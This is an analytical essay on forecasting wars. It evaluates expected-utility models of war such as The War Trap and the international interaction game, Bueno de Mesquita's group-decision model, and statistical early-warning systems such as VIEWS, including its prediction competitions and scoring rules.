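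Misperception is a problem for the theory but could help forecasters. Gartzke cites an earlier remark by Fearon that academics can predict outcomes better than leaders only if the leaders have significant cognitive biases. If governments regularly overrate their own armies, an outsider who knows this can correct for it and foresee a war that neither government expects.

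## Expected-utility models tested on past wars and real forecasts

Bargaining theory explains how rational governments can end up at war, but gives no numbers for a particular pair of states. In *The War Trap*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita tried to supply them by calculating from historical data whether one government could expect to gain by attacking another, then comparing the results with actual wars. His figures are still the best-known evidence that a rational actor model can predict war, although they support a narrower claim than many readers assume.

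### How The War Trap values an attack

The calculation starts from the ordinary formula for expected utility. If P is the attacker's chance of winning, W the value of a victory and L the (negative) value of a defeat, then

E(U) = P × W + (1 − P) × L.

A government might attack if its score is positive but has no rational reason to if its score is negative. The formula has no separate term for the cost of fighting.

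Bueno de Mesquita could not look up how governments privately rated their chances over 150 years, so he used proxies. Entropic Thoughts' *War*, a blogger's admiring summary of the book, describes three. The first is a state's power, measured as its share of the world total for things such as population, metal production, fuel consumption and military spending. The second is distance, which reduces the power a state can bring to bear on another, and the two sides' strengths determine P. The third is the similarity between the two states' sets of military alliances, scored from −1 to 1, which stands in for how far their policies agree. The theory assumes that a winner can make the loser adopt its policies entirely, so the less two states agree, the more each can gain or lose.

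Suppose A has 6% of the world's capabilities, of which distance leaves it 4% to use against B, and B has 2%. A's chance of winning is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If their alliances have a similarity of 0.2, a victory would raise it to 1, a gain of 0.8, and a defeat would cost A the same amount. Attacking is worth 0.67 × 0.8 − 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.27. With s for similarity, this simple version of the formula becomes

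E(U) = (2P − 1)(1 − s).

The second bracket is never negative, so the score is positive only when P is above one half. Alliances affect the size of the score but not whether it is positive. In this form the theory amounts to little more than the claim that states attack when they are stronger, after an allowance for distance. Two equally strong states on different continents would both have negative scores.

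The book's full model adds terms for help from third parties and for expected changes in the other state's policies. These terms let alliances change the sign of the score. They also produce odd predictions, such as that close allies are more likely to fight each other than sworn enemies are, because an ally's policies have more room to get worse. Entropic Thoughts mentions the American and Soviet interventions in their own allies' countries during the Cold War, and reports that wars between allies have been more common than wars between apparent foes. That is only weak support for the theory, since allies are often neighbours and neighbours have many other reasons to fight.

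### Who starts a war, and whether one starts

Bueno de Mesquita's measures of expected utility were crude, but they distinguished the initiators of wars from their opponents impressively well. In the wars he examined, about 76% of the initiators had positive expected utility, compared with 14% of their opponents. If someone picks one side of a war at random and finds that it scored positive, the probability that it was the initiator is 0.76/(0.76 + 0.14), or 84%.

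But every case in that comparison is a war. The 14% is the share of attacked states that scored positive, while a forecaster of war onset needs to know the share among pairs that stayed at peace. If that share were also 14%, a positive score would have a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.14, or 5.4. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 per pair per year, it would raise the probability of war to about 5 in 10,000.

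The true share seems to be higher than 14%. Entropic Thoughts gives a 68% chance that a random pair of countries scores negative, so about a third score positive, and nearly all random pairs are at peace. The likelihood ratio then falls to 0.76/0.32, or 2.4, and a positive score raises the probability of war only to 2.4 in 10,000. A negative score lowers it to about 0.35 in 10,000. The theory therefore does separate more dangerous pairs from less dangerous ones, since war is roughly seven times as likely for pairs with positive scores as for pairs with negative scores. But it would be useless as an alarm, because it would flag 3,200 of every 10,000 pairs, and on average only 0.76 of those would go to war.

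Given these numbers, negative expected utility also seems unlikely to explain most of the peace in the world. Some countries could, by this calculation, profit from attacking a neighbour but never do. One explanation, from bargaining theory, is that a state that would gain from war can often get a concession without fighting.

The theory treats positive expected utility as a necessary condition for starting a war, yet about a quarter of the initiators had negative scores. The measures may have been wrong in those cases, or the leaders may have misjudged their chances, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

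### Wagner's critique

The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner (1984) argued in *War and Expected-Utility Theory* that Bueno de Mesquita's theory does not follow from the assumption that leaders maximise expected utility, and he doubted that the test had much to do with expected utility. The theory's formula, for example, leaves out the concessions that a threat might win.

Wagner also objected that the version Bueno de Mesquita actually tested could more plausibly be read as a form of a rival theory that the book claimed to have discredited. The reduced formula above illustrates the problem. A researcher could propose, without using expected utility, that states attack weaker states nearby. That theory would make many of the same predictions, and the 76% would support both theories equally.

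Wagner also noticed ten cases in which the book reports an expected utility of .000 or −.000, which he took to be tiny positive and negative numbers rounded to zero. Whether each case counts for or against the theory depends on digits beyond the third decimal place, and shares of world steel production cannot support that much precision.

### War and Reason, and the test on the whole world

In *War and Reason* (1992), Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman replaced the single formula with a game between two states, called the international interaction game. Each state first decides whether to make a demand. The other can accept it or make a counter-demand. If the demands conflict, either state can offer a compromise or use force, and the target of force can give in or fight back. The game can end in eight ways. The states can keep the status quo or reach a compromise, or either state can accept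 the other's demand, give in to force, or use force and meet resistance.

Researchers solve such a game by working backwards from the end. Suppose A values the status quo at 0, B's surrender to force at 50 and a fight at −10. The older formula would predict no attack, because A prefers the status quo to a fight. In the game, A's choice also depends on how B would respond. If B values surrender at −50 and a fight at −60, it will surrender, so A uses force and gets its way without a war. If B instead values a fight at −40, it will resist, and A will foresee this and not use force. Gilligan, who reviewed the book, thought it a substantial improvement on the earlier work, particularly because it modelled how states respond to each other.

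The book compares two versions of the theory, one in which domestic politics puts no extra constraint on leaders and one in which it does. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman found the domestic version more consistent with history, but they had tested it on only 707 dyad-years, all from Europe between 1816 and 1970. That averages fewer than five pairs of states a year. Today, the world's pairs of states produce 26 times the whole sample in a single year.

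The political scientists Bennett and Stam (2000), in *A Universal Test of an Expected Utility Theory of War*, then ran the test on the whole international system from 1816 to 1984. They wrote a program, EUGene, to generate the expected-utility data. For each pair of states in each year, they compared the outcome that the game's domestic version predicted with what the two states did. They used multinomial logit, a regression that estimates how each variable changes the odds of several possible outcomes, to check whether the game's predictions still mattered after controlling for other variables.

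In Bennett and Stam's tests, the model's predictions correlated with behaviour among politically relevant pairs of states, which usually means neighbours and pairs that include a major power. Among all pairs, the relationship was less clear, and the main predictions were associated with a smaller increase in the odds of conflict. Their companion paper, *A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game*, shows the same pattern using the original methods. Bennett and Stam nevertheless concluded that their results "support the prior findings", as quoted in To Prove Nothing's *Bennett and Stam* (2008).

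The weaker result among all pairs matters to a forecaster because anyone with a map and a list of major powers can pick out the politically relevant pairs, which removes most of the pairs that will never fight. The game theory has to add something to that simple filter. Bennett and Stam's results suggest that it adds some information, but less than the original European test implied.

A later book by the same two researchers, *The Behavioral Origins of War*, was less favourable. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, they found that other variables outperformed the game's. They also found that the game predicted behaviour fairly well in Europe and somewhat less well in the Middle East and Asia. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was less common when the game predicted war than when it did not.

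Bennett and Stam suggested that the game assumes distinctly Western preferences. The political scientist writing at Duck of Minerva disagreed, partly because the Americas are themselves mostly Western. He also pointed out that an analyst can infer a government's preferences from its behaviour only by assuming that it was playing this particular game. His own explanation was that a game between two unified states leaves out civil wars, which leaders in the two problem regions have faced far more often than interstate wars. This seems more plausible than the cultural explanation, although he didn't test it directly. Both regions have also had fewer than half as many interstate wars as Europe, so part of the reversal could be chance. Whatever the cause, an analyst who validated the model on Europe and then applied it to Latin America would have made worse predictions than one who ignored it.

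### How often the attacker wins

*The War Trap* also made a simpler argument for rationality: if governments calculate before they attack, attackers should usually win. Bueno de Mesquita counted 58 interstate wars between 1815 and 1974 and found that the attacker won 42, or 72%. Lindley and Schildkraut repeated the count with 79 wars up to 1991 in *Is War Rational?*, a 2005 working paper, and got only 55%. They also found that attackers had become much less successful over time. The figures below average the results from two datasets, Correlates of War and a related one on militarised disputes.

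| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 (part of the row above) | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation and misperception now dominate decisions to go to war. That conclusion depends on how they decide who started a war and what they count as a miscalculation.

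The datasets often disagree about who started a war. The disputes data record the first militarised action of any kind, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut mainly use another category from the same data, which treats the state that wanted to change the status quo as the initiator. This avoids the absurd result for Poland but creates others, making Russia the initiator of the Russo-Japanese War and the Arab states the initiators of the Six-Day War in 1967, although Japan and Israel attacked first.

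Recoding the initiators in their published list of wars reverses the result for several famous wars but hardly changes the share that initiators won. The initiators they identify won 8 of the 23 wars after 1945, according to the Correlates of War record of outcomes. If the initiator is instead the side that first attacked in strength, three defeats become victories (the 1956 Sinai war, the Six-Day War and the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras) and two victories become defeats (Vietnam and the 1965 Kashmir war), which brings the total to 9 of 23.

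Draws matter more, because Correlates of War lists none before 1900 and six after 1945. Excluding draws, the initiator's success rate fell from 78% (25 of 32) to 47% (8 of 17). That is still a large fall, but it means recent initiators won about half of decisive wars, compared with about a third of all wars (8 of 23). The recent sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for 8 in 23 runs from about 19% to 55%.

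The definition of miscalculation is a more serious weakness. Lindley and Schildkraut assumed that states start wars to win them, so they counted every failure as a miscalculation without examining what leaders knew or how they decided. But a rational government may attack with poor odds if it expects worse ones later. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, the declining state was right to fight with only a 40% chance of victory, so about 60 out of 100 such states would lose without having miscalculated.

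Lindley and Schildkraut anticipate part of this objection. They discuss Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, who by many accounts knew in 1973 that he could not defeat Israel but hoped that a war would bring international pressure for the return of lost territory. They reply that Sadat would still have preferred to win, and that nobody argues that initiators have come to prefer losing. This is true but does not answer the point about odds, since a leader can prefer victory and still rationally accept a high risk of defeat. The success rate may have fallen because leaders' judgement has worsened, because attackers are more desperate, or because weak states now give in before the fighting starts, which leaves only the harder fights in the record.

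Their figures on relative strength bear more directly on *The War Trap*, because its probability of victory comes from similar data. Initiators with at least three times the target's capabilities won 62% of their wars, and other initiators won about half. The strongest initiators won 72% of the 30 wars that no other state joined after the first day, but only 25% of the 8 that others did join. After 1945 the strongest initiators won 42% of their wars. If measured power predicts the winner this poorly, then P in the formula is often far from the attacker's real chance of winning, and probably from the attacker's own estimate too.

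Since 1945, states that started wars have failed to win about two in three, so a state's probable defeat is a poor reason for forecasters to predict that it won't attack. This holds whether or not the losers were irrational.

### The group-decision model and its 90% record

Bueno de Mesquita is better known outside political science for a different model, which forecasts how negotiations and policy disputes will end. It is also called an expected utility model, so readers can easily mistake its forecasting record for evidence about *The War Trap*. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) explains both this model and a successor to it.

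An analyst first places the possible outcomes on a line, for example an invented scale from 0 (no sanctions) to 100 (a full embargo). Experts then name the players, the people and organisations that can affect the decision, and estimate three things for each: its current position on the line, its potential influence, and how high a priority it gives the issue (salience).

| Player | Position | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience |
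|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Prime minister | 60 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Army | 90 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |

The average position, weighted by the last column, is about 47. The weighted median is 60, because neither the finance ministry nor the army has half the total weight. Either number could serve as a forecast without any game theory.

The model goes further by asking whether each player will challenge each of the others. If A challenges B, B resists with a probability equal to its salience, S. A then wins with probability P, which depends on the two players' power and their likely supporters. If B doesn't resist, A wins outright. So a challenge is worth

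S × [P × (value of winning) + (1 − P) × (value of losing)] + (1 − S) × (value of winning).

With S = 0.8, P = 0.6, a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, challenging B is worth 0.68 to A. A compares this with the value of doing nothing. B may then stay where it is or drift towards the median on its own, and the model treats these as equally likely unless the analyst has better information. If B staying put is worth 0.5 to A and B drifting is worth 0.7, doing nothing is worth 0.6, so A challenges. The model repeats the calculation for every pair of players, from both points of view.

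The claim that this method is about 90% accurate comes mainly from Stanley Feder's evaluations of its use at the CIA. Ray and Russett (1996), in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, trace one of these evaluations to a declassified article from the agency's internal journal. They note that most of the forecasts came from a company that Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues founded in 1981 as Policon and later renamed Decision Insights. By 2011 Bueno de Mesquita could cite more than 1,700 cases. He acknowledged that the meaning of "90%" was not as clear as he would like, because most assessments did not explain how they measured accuracy.

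Feder's 1995 evaluation counted a forecast as "on target" if it pointed in the right direction and as a "bull's eye" if it was exactly right. The model was on target about 90% of the time, but so were the government analysts who had supplied its inputs, as the forecasting researcher Kesten Green pointed out in 2002. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the bull's eyes. The model hit the bull's eye about 60% of the time and the analysts half as often, and when the two disagreed, the model proved right.

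Green's comparison shows that the 90% figure is weak evidence of the model's value, because the experts could do as well without it. The 60% against 30% is much better evidence that the calculation added something to what the experts knew. But it has little to do with the outbreak of war, because Feder was judging forecasts of how known disputes would be resolved, where an analyst can often guess the right direction. Rare events are hard to forecast because the forecaster has to pick out the few cases in which anything happens at all.

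Bueno de Mesquita's successor model adds a fourth input, resolve, which measures how strongly a player prefers holding its position to reaching a deal. Players are unsure whether their rivals are hawks or doves and whether those rivals would retaliate under pressure, and they update these beliefs by Bayes' rule. With 10 players, each round involves 90 two-player games. He tested the model on European Union decisions whose outcomes were already known. The errors below are in points on a 0–100 scale, with all players given equal influence.

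| Method | Median error, 9 issues | Mean error, 9 issues | Median error, 162 issues | Mean error, 162 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 7.7 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 22.8 |
| Old model | 18.5 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Weighted average of starting positions | 12.5 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 22.5 |

The new model was clearly the best on the nine issues for which experts had estimated resolve. Bueno de Mesquita had no such estimates for the other 162, so he gave every player the middle value of 50. On those issues, the new model did about as well as the simple weighted average, which the political scientist Christopher Achen had already found to match or beat more complex models on these data. When Bueno de Mesquita instead weighted influence partly by formal voting power, the simple average had the smaller median and mean errors. The old model, which had the 90% record, did worse than the simple average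 in every comparison.

He objects that the European Union is a poor setting for the test, because its members bargain repeatedly and trade favours, while his models assume a contest with threats. On 37 issues that he considered more competitive, the new model had a mean error of 16.9, compared with 19.4 for the weighted average. This is a reasonable defence, but the clearest advantage comes from nine issues and depends on the estimates of resolve. Without those estimates, the new model's mean error on the nine issues rose to 22.2, nearly double that of the simple average.

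Outsiders have found the older method difficult to check. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011) wrote that the open literature contained no clear statement of it, despite the many publications about it. They worked for Australia's defence science organisation and had to piece the method together from scattered sources. Ray and Russett mention that a graduate student had earlier replicated the software, so the task was possible. More generally, *Usefulness of Agent-Based Simulation in Testing Collective Decision-Making Models* notes that developers of such models seldom release their code and that implementations vary considerably.

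Bueno de Mesquita put versions of the new model online for others to run, but his article does not set out all the model's rules, so a reader could not rebuild it from the article alone. He calls some of the rules arbitrary, including the one that decides when the players stop bargaining.

### Fitting past wars and forecasting new ones

Tests on past wars can provide strong evidence against a theory, as the reversed predictions in Africa and the Americas did against the interaction game, but they provide weaker evidence that a theory can forecast. A researcher who already knows which wars happened can choose, even unintentionally, measures and cases that suit the theory. Bennett and Stam's test is partly protected from this bias because Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman had specified the game before anyone tested it outside Europe.

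High scores on past cases can also mislead. The deterrence model of Signorino and Tarar (2006) correctly "predicts" over 96% of potential attackers' actions and over 93% of crisis outcomes. These figures measure how well the model fits its data, and a model with enough adjustable parts can fit old crises closely and still fail on the next one. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) showed that more data does not always help, because a standard regression that ignores states' strategic choices gives biased estimates even as the sample grows.

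*The War Trap* is also hard to use for forecasting when a war will start. Population, steel production and distance change slowly or not at all, and most alliances last for years, so a pair of states will usually have about the same score in the year before a war as in the year it begins. The theory may identify a dangerous pair, but it does little to explain why they would fight this year and not last year.

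Making forecasts in advance prevents researchers from fitting the theory to the outcome. Ray and Russett cite an article on Northeast Asia by Bueno de Mesquita and Chae-Han Kim. It appeared after the United Nations vote it concerned, but the journal's editor confirmed that he had accepted it before the vote. One such forecast is weak evidence, and a list of successes that the forecaster selects afterwards is not much better. Bueno de Mesquita says he agrees with the psychologist Philip Tetlock on a stricter standard, a tournament in which competing methods answer the same questions.

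## Statistical early-warning systems

Peace researchers at PRIO in Norway and Uppsala University in Sweden have twice run the kind of tournament that Bueno de Mesquita and Tetlock favour. They also run VIEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System), which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. An early-warning system is a model or office that regularly estimates the risk of conflict by place and period. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, although PRIO rarely learns how.

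The VIEWS models estimate what usually happened next in places with similar conditions, without assuming anything about what governments want. Their estimates are in effect base rates for very narrow reference classes. The models are good at predicting violence in places that already have it, and much worse at predicting it in places that don't.

### How VIEWS turns data into a forecast

VIEWS forecasts the number of deaths per month in "state-based" conflict, which is UCDP's term for fighting with a state on at least one side. It makes these forecasts for whole countries and for the cells of PRIO-GRID, a map of squares half a degree wide (about 55 km at the equator). Africa and the Middle East contain 13,110 of these cells. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report that 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months have no such deaths.

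The inputs include recent deaths in and around the cell, protests, population, geography, the economy and political institutions. Many of the models are random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree uses a random sample of the past cases and inputs. It divides the cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone died in the cell in the last three months, until each group contains similar cases. Its forecast for a new case is what happened next in the group that case falls into.

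Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) describe a model of this type in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. One part estimates the probability that anyone will die in a cell in a given month. Another part, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people will die. If the probability is 4%, the finished forecast is a list of 1,000 possible outcomes, of which 960 are zero and 40 come from the second part. Conflict data arrive late, so they had to forecast all of 2018 with data that ended in October 2017. They trained a separate model for each month, from three to fourteen months ahead.

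A complicated model is only worth using if it beats a simple one. The simplest baseline is "no change", which repeats the last month on record. A better one, which the VIEWS team calls Conflictology, is a pure base rate that has been hard to beat. It treats a country's death counts from the past twelve months as twelve equally likely outcomes for each future month. If a country had nine months with no deaths and three with 5, 10 and 40 deaths, Conflictology gives a 75% chance of no deaths and a 1 in 12 chance of each of the other counts.

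### The systems before VIEWS

The American government paid for the earlier large systems. In 1994 it commissioned a group of academics, the State Failure Task Force (later the Political Instability Task Force), to find out which countries were likely to collapse into civil war or lose their governments. Its best-known model, which Jack Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010, used only four inputs: the type of political regime, infant mortality, the number of neighbours in conflict, and state discrimination against minorities. Regime type mattered most, and partial democracies split between hostile factions had the highest risk. The model was over 80% accurate in distinguishing countries that became unstable within two years from those that stayed stable.

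That figure comes from a sample in which the task force matched each onset with a few stable countries, but stable countries make up a much larger share of the real world. If onsets occur in 2% of country-years and the model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, only about one alarm in 13 is correct. The model can help draw up a list of countries to watch, but it does not identify which of them will collapse.

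In 2007 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) to produce forecasts over shorter periods. It covered 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific and five kinds of event, including rebellion, ethnic or religious violence, and international crises. Software turned millions of news reports into records of who had done what to whom, which gave the models inputs that changed weekly. The programme's manager, Sean O'Brien, reported in 2010 that the best team, led by Lockheed Martin, had achieved accuracy above 80% on data from 2005 and 2006 that it had kept out of training. But most rebellions and most periods of peace continue from one quarter to the next, so a forecaster can be right most of the time without predicting any onsets.

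Academic theories of civil war helped these projects less than one might expect. In *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (2010), Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke examined two leading statistical models of civil war, one of them Fearon and Laitin's. With an alarm threshold of 50%, Fearon and Laitin's model identified none of the 107 onsets in the data it was fitted to. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke also removed the model's variables one at a time. Removing some of the statistically significant ones made the predictions almost no worse, and most of the model's predictive power came from population and income.

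A cause can be statistically significant and still nearly useless for prediction, because a significance test measures only whether the risk differs between groups, not whether the difference is large enough to matter for a forecast. Suppose that 3,000 country-years with mountains have a 2.5% risk of civil war and 3,000 without have a 1.5% risk. The data will contain about 75 onsets in the first group and 45 in the second, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Yet a forecaster who knows which country-years have mountains improves on the Brier score of a flat 2% forecast by only 0.13%, and has an AUC of 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

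VIEWS relied much more heavily on recent violence. The 2020 version predicted which African grid cells would have state-based violence over a 36-month test period, using only data from before that period. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) compares its scores with those of a no-change forecast. VIEWS had an AUC of 0.92 against 0.62, and an average precision (precision averaged over all possible alarm thresholds) of 0.27 against 0.13. Guessing would have an average precision of about 0.005, because about 0.5% of cell-months had violence, so VIEWS was far better than chance at picking out dangerous cells. Its Brier score of 0.0046 was less impressive, because although it beat no-change (0.007), it was only slightly better than the score of about 0.005 that a constant forecast of 0.5% for every cell would have earned.

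### The competition of 2020–21

In the first VIEWS competition, teams forecast the change in deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021, using data through August 2020. They measured deaths on a logarithmic scale, as ln(deaths + 1), so a rise from 0 to 10 deaths counted the same as a rise from 10 to 120. An independent committee scored the forecasts.

At the country level, Felix Ettensperger's combination of machine-learning models had the lowest average squared error, 0.656. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh came next with 0.732, using topics extracted from news articles. An error of 0.656 means being wrong by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical month, although a few very large misses account for much of it. At the grid level, Vito D'Orazio and Yu Lin had the lowest error, 0.025, ahead of Benjamin Radford with 0.031. Grid errors are smaller only because the grid data contain many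 more zeros.

All nine country models beat the organisers' benchmark. But on TADDA, a score that adds up absolute errors and penalises forecasts in the wrong direction, a forecast of no change anywhere beat all nine. Both results are possible because squared and absolute errors favour different forecasts. A forecaster minimises squared errors by giving the average of the possible outcomes, which even a small chance of a large war can raise, and absolute errors by giving the middle outcome, which for most countries is no change. TADDA could therefore favour a forecast that never gave a warning. The committee decided to ignore it and used squared errors alone.

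Results at the grid level were more mixed. D'Orazio and Lin beat the no-change forecast in some months even on TADDA. In *Predicting (de-)Escalation of Sub-National Violence Using Gradient Boosting*, Vestby, Brandsch and colleagues (2022) report that their model had a marginally higher squared error than the VIEWS baseline.

The individual errors are more informative than the rankings. Almost every country model forecast too much violence in Libya and Burkina Faso, which already had wars. Most failed to predict the violence in Tanzania, where Islamic State fighters from Mozambique crossed the border in October 2020. War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region that November and killed more than 1,300 people in a single month, enough to dominate the country-level scores. The organisers had already found the same tendency in the first version of VIEWS, which overestimated the risk that conflicts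 would continue and underestimated the risk of conflict in countries that had been peaceful (Hegre 2020).

A weighted average of all the competition entries did better than the typical entry but worse than the best single models. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre argue that complex models, and especially combinations of them, are probably detecting something real that nobody can yet express as a theory. The committee also objected that a forecast based on a country's history of violence gives diplomats little to work with, since they cannot change that history.

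### The challenge of 2023/24

For the second contest, thirteen teams submitted 24 models that forecast a full probability distribution for each month. Hegre and colleagues point out that a single expected number can hide the most important information. For example, a forecast with a 60% chance of two deaths and one with a 1% chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but a government would want to prepare for them quite differently.

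The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths and y is the number that occurred, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is equivalent to asking, for every possible x, whether deaths will exceed it, and adding up the Brier scores of the answers. Lower is better. When a forecast gives only one number, the CRPS is simply how far that number was from the truth.

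The teams forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data that would have been available beforehand, and a period that was still in the future, July 2024 to June 2025. Simple benchmarks were also scored on the past years.

| Country-level benchmark | CRPS, 2018–2023 | CRPS, 2022 | CRPS, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
| No change since the last month on record | 158.2 | 131.0 | 679.0 |
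| Conflictology | 49.4 | 124.0 | 50.4 |
| Same worldwide distribution for every country | 56.2 | 120.3 | 52.7 |

Conflictology was the best of the four overall, 13% better than forecasting peace everywhere, but in 2022 it did worse than a benchmark that gives every country the same forecast. It used data from the twelve months to October 2021. Most of that period fell before the war in Afghanistan ended in August, and it included only low-level fighting in Ukraine, so conflictology probably predicted too much violence in Afghanistan and too little in Ukraine. Relying on recent violence causes errors when wars end as well as when they begin. The no-change forecast failed badly in 2023, most likely because its data ended during the war in Tigray, a month before a peace agreement.

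At the grid level, Mittermaier and colleagues beat the benchmarks in every test year. The table compares the CRPS of their main model with that of the best benchmark each year. This is a strict test because nobody could have known in advance which benchmark would do best.

| Year | Tree-based model | Best benchmark | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5% |
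| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 4% |

The advantage almost disappeared in 2021 and 2022, when the war in Ethiopia dominated the death toll. An error in forecasting one very large war can offset almost all the improvement in this score from better forecasts for thousands of cells.

Mittermaier and colleagues argue that small differences in CRPS can reflect sizeable differences in quality when nearly every cell is at zero, and they support this with simulated data. The log score, another of the contest's measures, also supports their argument. It depends on the probability a forecast gave to roughly the right number of deaths, and no single war can dominate it. By this measure, their model was 26% to 31% better each year than a forecast of no deaths. The model therefore has skill at identifying where people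 will die, but much less at predicting how many.

The model was also better at predicting places than dates. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the model's possible outcomes were zero, but considerable violence followed. In other cells close to active fighting, the model predicted a noticeable risk of violence, but none occurred.

As of February 2025, PRIO reported that the Conflictology benchmark was ahead of the more elaborate methods in the true future window, at both the country and grid levels. At the country level, its closest competitors were a model by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius, which tracks how countries move between states such as peace and escalation, and a fairly conventional statistical model by Patrick Brandt. After the window closed, VIEWS ranked the tree-based models of Mittermaier and colleagues first among the grid-level contributions.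 That ranking did not include benchmarks, so it does not show whether these models overtook Conflictology.

### A forecast for the year ahead

VIEWS also publishes annual forecasts that are easier to check. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Both results are much better than chance, but a list copied from the previous year is a better benchmark. Such a list would probably do well too, because the deadliest wars usually last for years. PRIO does not give that list's score.

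The forecast for 2026 shows how cautious the model is about very large wars.

| Country | Deaths recorded per month, January–October 2025 | Deaths forecast per month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 5,960 | 2,360 |
| Palestine/Israel | 1,400 | 640 |
| Sudan | 720 | 360 |

In all three cases the model forecast that deaths would fall by half or more. The forecasts are averages over possible outcomes, and PRIO says they include the chance that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza would end. For Ukraine, a 60% chance that the war stopped at once and a 40% chance that it continued unchanged would give about the 2,360 deaths a month that the model forecast. The Ukraine forecast may also be low because the training data lacks wars this deadly, which tends to pull forecasts towards more ordinary numbers. PRIO warns that the forecasts tend to be conservative. It still treated the number for Sudan as an alarm,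 because that number had more than doubled within a month.

### Why first onsets are the hard problem

Recent violence is the strongest predictor in all these systems, partly because wars create the conditions for more war. Fighting leaves behind weapons, unemployed soldiers, a weaker government and people with reasons for revenge. Another reason is that deaths are the only input researchers can measure for every month and every cell. Income, terrain and political institutions, like the inputs to *The War Trap*, change too slowly to explain when a war starts, and most countries report them once a year or less. Von der Maase points out that deaths also serve as a proxy for things nobody can measure at that scale, such as the collapse of a local ceasefire.

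Recent violence is the best predictor of conflict, but it is missing in a country that has been at peace for years. Mueller and Rauh call this the hard problem of conflict prediction, because forecasts are most valuable before the first violence, when prevention is cheapest. To address it, they reduced more than four million newspaper articles to a set of topics and tracked how the mix of topics changed within each country. Because they compared each country with its own past, the model could raise its estimate for a peaceful country when the coverage changed, and they found the topics particularly useful in such countries.

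Published scores seldom separate new conflicts from continuing ones, but some allow a rough comparison. If the no-change forecast in von der Maase's test is treated as a yes-or-no prediction, its AUC of 0.62 implies that it caught only about a quarter of the violent cell-months. The rest were in cells that had been quiet in the last month of data. VIEWS, with an AUC of 0.92, could still rank many of those cells correctly, and most of them were probably close to existing wars. For new conflicts in whole countries, the closest comparison is Fearon and Laitin's model. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke calculated an AUC of about 0.76 on the data used to fit it, and a later test by Ward, Metternich and colleagues on the years 2000 to 2009 gave 0.65. Both figures are well below the 0.92 for VIEWS, though newer models may do better.

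Some models in the 2023/24 challenge could not have predicted a first onset. In their preprint on the challenge, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) note this about an entry that estimates each country's distribution from its own past deaths. The same is true of Conflictology, which gives war a probability of exactly zero if a country has had twelve quiet months. Conflictology could lead the rankings despite this defect, which suggests that the contest did not reward predicting new wars very much.

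Knowing the risk of a new war barely improves a forecaster's expected CRPS, the contest's main score. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance of a war that would kill 500 people in a given month. A forecaster who rules out war has an expected CRPS of 0.01 × 500 = 5. One who knows and reports the true risk has an expected CRPS of 0.01 × 0.99 × 500 = 4.95, which is 1% better. On the contest's log score, the same knowledge would improve the result by about 18%. A ministry that cares about new wars should give more weight to the log score or, better still, ask for a separate score on countries that were at peace when the forecast was made.

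### Wars between states

VIEWS provides little information about wars between states. Its category of state-based conflict includes them, but the models forecast deaths by location, not by pair of states. A high forecast for one country could mean a civil war, an invasion or both, and it does not identify an attacker. There are also very few interstate wars to train the models on. At the historical rate of one new interstate war every two years, data beginning in 1990 would contain about 17 onsets.

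No benchmark based on past deaths could have anticipated an invasion as large as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Between 2018 and 2023, nine of the ten largest monthly errors for a forecast of no deaths came from Ethiopia and Ukraine, and six of those nine were in 2022.

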